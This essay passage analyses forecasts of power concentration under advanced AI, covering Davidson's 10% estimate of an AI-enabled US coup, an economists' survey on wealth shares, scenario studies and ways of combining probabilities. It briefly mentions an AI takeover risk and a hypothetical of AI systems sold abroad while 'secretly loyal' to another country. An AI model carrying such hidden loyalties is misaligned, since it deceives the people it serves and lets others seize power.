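Spread over 30 years, 2% is about 0.07% a year, roughly a thirtieth of an average country's chance of a successful coup in Powell and Thyne's data, even though Davidson's figure also covers executive coups. So he starts from the view that America is unusually safe. He then multiplies the risk by five because he expects AI to improve quickly while the companies face almost no regulation and the president is poorly constrained.

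The interviewer also asked about the next five years, and Davidson didn't give a number. He said there was some risk, but only because AI might automate AI research. In his scenario, that automation happens within three years, a few people control superintelligent AI a year later, and the power grab comes a year after that.

Davidson expects the danger to arise and be settled within about four years, possibly without an election in between. He expects that the country will then have either lost its democracy or filled its institutions with AI systems that protect democracy better than people do now. Most of the 10% therefore falls within a few years, though nobody knows which, so spreading it evenly over 30 years, with about 1.7% in the first five, would not reflect his view. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 should put much more of the 10% in the next five years than someone who expects AGI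 in 2045.

Davidson also gave 10% for the United States in his AXRP interview, this time with no date, and called the number "very made up". It is about the same as his estimate for a takeover by AI itself. He reached it by imagining two necessary steps with a 40% chance each, though these multiply to 16%. Then he wondered whether the total should be higher, since either a company head or a president could attempt a coup. Adding a 16% chance for each route would give 32%. His 10% seems best read as "clearly more than 2%, and probably less than a half".

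He also said "a hundred percent" when the Future of Life Institute's interviewer asked whether one chief executive ruling the world was plausible. He meant it was definitely plausible, not that it was certain to happen.

Davidson suggested several things to watch, including the gap between the top companies and open models, how far armies have automated, and whether Congress and the courts can see how companies and the executive use dangerous capabilities.

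### Wealth in 2030 and 2050

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that included forecasts about wealth from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants about eight hours on average. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, so those who took part may not be typical, although reweighting the economists by experience and continent made little difference to most results.

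Participants considered three levels of AI capability in 2030. With slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14%. Their answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 16.8% to 60% for slow progress and from 6.7% to 20% for rapid progress.

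The participants then forecast how much of American wealth the richest tenth of households would hold. The figure was 71.2% in 2023. These are the median forecasts:

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, if progress is rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 73.2% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| AI experts | 72.9% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 72.1% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 75% |
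| General public | 72% | 75% | 75% | 80% |

The "overall" columns include each person's own view of how fast AI will progress. A share of 80% would be the highest since the late 1930s. Unlike the other groups, the superforecasters expect rapid progress to add only half a percentage point by 2050.

Labour's share of output is more useful for comparing slow and rapid AI progress. It was about 55% in 2025, and the median economist expects it to fall by 2050 to 52% if progress is slow and 45% if progress is rapid. AI experts expect 40% with rapid progress.

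The wealth forecasts imply a very uneven division of the gains. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economists' growth forecasts lead to an American economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050 with rapid progress, against $43.7 trillion in the overall forecast. If wealth grows in proportion to output, the poorer nine tenths of households would hold almost the same amount in either case, 20% of the larger total or 25% of the smaller one. Nearly all the extra wealth from rapid progress would go to the richest tenth. The median household's income would still rise, from $81,000 in 2023 to about $100,000 a year with rapid progress or $92,000 with slow progress.

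These figures also imply a rough probability. A median forecast of 80% means that the typical economist thinks the share is about as likely to be above 80% as below it. Multiplying a half by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives about a 7% chance of both rapid progress and the richest tenth holding more than 80% in 2050. The chance of passing 80% at any pace of progress must be higher.

But the richest tenth of American households includes more than ten million households. Their share of wealth could reach 80% whether that wealth was spread fairly widely among them or held mostly by a few hundred families. The questions are about growth, work, income and wealth in the United States, so they don't cover who would govern or what would happen in other countries. In another set of forecasts, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health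 and Wealth Without Happiness*, participants argued that the benefits of rapid progress would probably be uneven across the world.

### Why the economists expect so little change

The growth forecasts are surprisingly low given how capable AI is in the rapid scenario. In that scenario, the median economist expects growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, with a range from 1% to 7%, and the median AI expert expects 5.3%. Philip Trammell co-wrote the survey, but the argument he and Patel make about inherited fortunes assumes returns on capital far above today's. Davidson's argument about outgrowing the world also depends on growth of tens of percent a year.

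Most of the economists seem to reject that premise rather than the reasoning that follows from it. In written comments, they said that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, and that shortages of energy, chips and data centres would slow AI down. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different views of how very capable AI would affect it, and much less from how soon people expected such AI to arrive. If that is right, evidence that output was growing quickly, or that robots were building more robots, would do far more to settle the disagreement than further benchmark records.

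Historical growth rates come from economies that still needed workers, so forecasts based on them are decent evidence about the next decade or so and weaker evidence about full automation. Many participants also thought rapid progress would make large-scale redistribution more likely, though the median economist gave a universal basic income less than a 1% chance of becoming American policy by the end of 2026.

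### Scenarios with no numbers attached

In *Advanced AI*, a study from the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) describe five ways the next few years could go. They chart the scenarios on two axes, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. They say that neither axis is precisely defined and that the positions are approximate.

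In the scenario The Plateau, progress stalls because developers run out of good data. Smaller and cheaper models catch up, and many people run them on their own devices. In one ending, AI is widely accessible by 2029. In the other, hackers strip the safeguards from a powerful open model, a wave of attacks follows, and governments ban the publication of large models. Small businesses then have to buy protection from the companies that sell closed models. In this second ending, wide access leads to a more concentrated supply of AI, much as in Barak's story of a panicked government.

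In Big AI, progress depends on computing power, which a few American companies control. Investors and regulators push developers to keep their best models closed. In one ending, a handful of firms become so dominant that governments can't challenge them.

Özcan and colleagues chose the five scenarios to differ from one another, to help officials plan, and say they aren't predicting any single outcome. The fraction of scenarios that end in concentration is therefore not an estimate of its probability. Adding detail also makes a scenario less likely, even though it makes it more vivid. If a scenario needs ten things to happen and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance.

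The chart is still a useful reminder that speed and concentration can vary separately. In the Plateau scenario, capabilities level off by late 2026. That hasn't happened, yet open models remain only months behind, so progress has so far been fast and access fairly wide. Even a precise position on the chart would describe only who develops AI, not who owns the gains or who governs.

### A percentage that measures value

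*Convergence and Compromise*, a Forethought paper by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives MacAskill's estimate that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is 5% to 10% of what it might be. This figure is easy to misread as the chance of a good or free future. MacAskill used to put it below 1%, moved closer to 10% after hearing new arguments, and lowered it slightly after studying them.

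An expected value of 7% could mean a 7% chance of the best possible future and a 93% chance of one worth nothing. It could equally mean that every likely future is worth 7%. To get from there to the chance of a distributed future, one would have to know how good each kind of future is on average:

| Average value of a distributed future | Average value of a concentrated future | Chance of a distributed future if the expected value is 7% |
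|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 13% |
| 12% | 2% | 50% |
| 7.5% | 2% | 91% |

The values are invented, but they show that the same 7% is consistent with almost any view about power. MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of their early readers thought even a global dictator might well bring about a mostly great future, by working out what is truly valuable and coming to care about it. They doubt this themselves, but someone who believed it could be optimistic about the future's value while being sure that one person would control everything.

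### Combining separate routes

Suppose someone gives each of three routes to concentration a 10% chance, say a coup, a company that outgrows the world and a slow build-up of inherited wealth. The chance that at least one happens depends on how the routes are related:

- If no two can happen together, the chances add up to 30%.
- If they are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.
- If they always occur together, it is 10%.

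The true figure is probably in between, because several routes depend on the same things. Suppose all three require an intelligence explosion, which has a 20% chance, and each then has an independent 50% chance. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one happens is 17.5%.

According to 80,000 Hours, experts disagree about which route matters most, and the routes could reinforce one another. This makes adding up the estimates for each route even riskier. If someone's 10% for a coup already includes coups funded by an enormous AI fortune, adding a separate 10% for the fortune counts some of the same futures twice. But if they estimated each route as if the others didn't exist, they left out the reinforcement, and the true total could be higher than a calculation that assumes independence suggests.

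Conditional estimates cause similar trouble. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked researchers how likely five scenarios were *given that* an existential catastrophe happens. A researcher who answered 20% for one scenario and thought the catastrophe had a 10% chance would be giving that scenario only a 2% chance overall.

Davidson's 10% cannot be combined arithmetically with the economists' wealth forecasts, because it is the probability of an event and they are predictions of the size of a share.

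### What the other 90% contains

If Davidson is right, the United States has about a 90% chance of avoiding an AI-enabled coup for 30 years. That doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that power will be widely shared, because about three quarters of the world's people already live under autocracy and his estimate doesn't cover whether they will become freer.

Davidson described one such outcome in the Future of Life Institute interview. In it, America stays democratic, but a few years later China's leader uses powerful AI to make his rule permanent, and the two countries either compete or make a deal. In a worse version, a democratic America arranges coups elsewhere, for example by selling India AI systems secretly loyal to American interests. In both cases, American voters would keep their rights, while hundreds of millions of people elsewhere would lose theirs or never gain any.

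The 10% also doesn't measure the chance of a fully concentrated future, because, as 80,000 Hours says, someone who seizes one institution may still be a long way from making all the important decisions about the future. The number of rulers matters too. Davidson thinks rule by ten people would be very bad but clearly better than rule by one, because ten people would bring more moral views and have to compromise.

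Someone could therefore accept Davidson's 10% for America and also believe there is a 10% chance that a few people will rule most of the world, a 30% chance of a distributed future and a 60% chance of something in between. Someone else could accept it and put the distributed future at 60% and something in between at 30%.

None of these authors directly compares how likely the two futures are. Davidson's figure is for one event in one country, Karger and colleagues forecast the wealth of a large group, Özcan and colleagues give no probabilities, and MacAskill's percentage is about value. None of the numbers comes from a standing question on a forecasting platform, where many people could update their answers and build a track record. A platform could easily ask whether the thousand richest people will own more than half of the world's wealth at the end of 2050, and whether more than half of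 the world's people will then live in electoral democracies. The answer to both could be yes, and a forecaster who gave each a high probability would be predicting one of the outcomes between the two futures.
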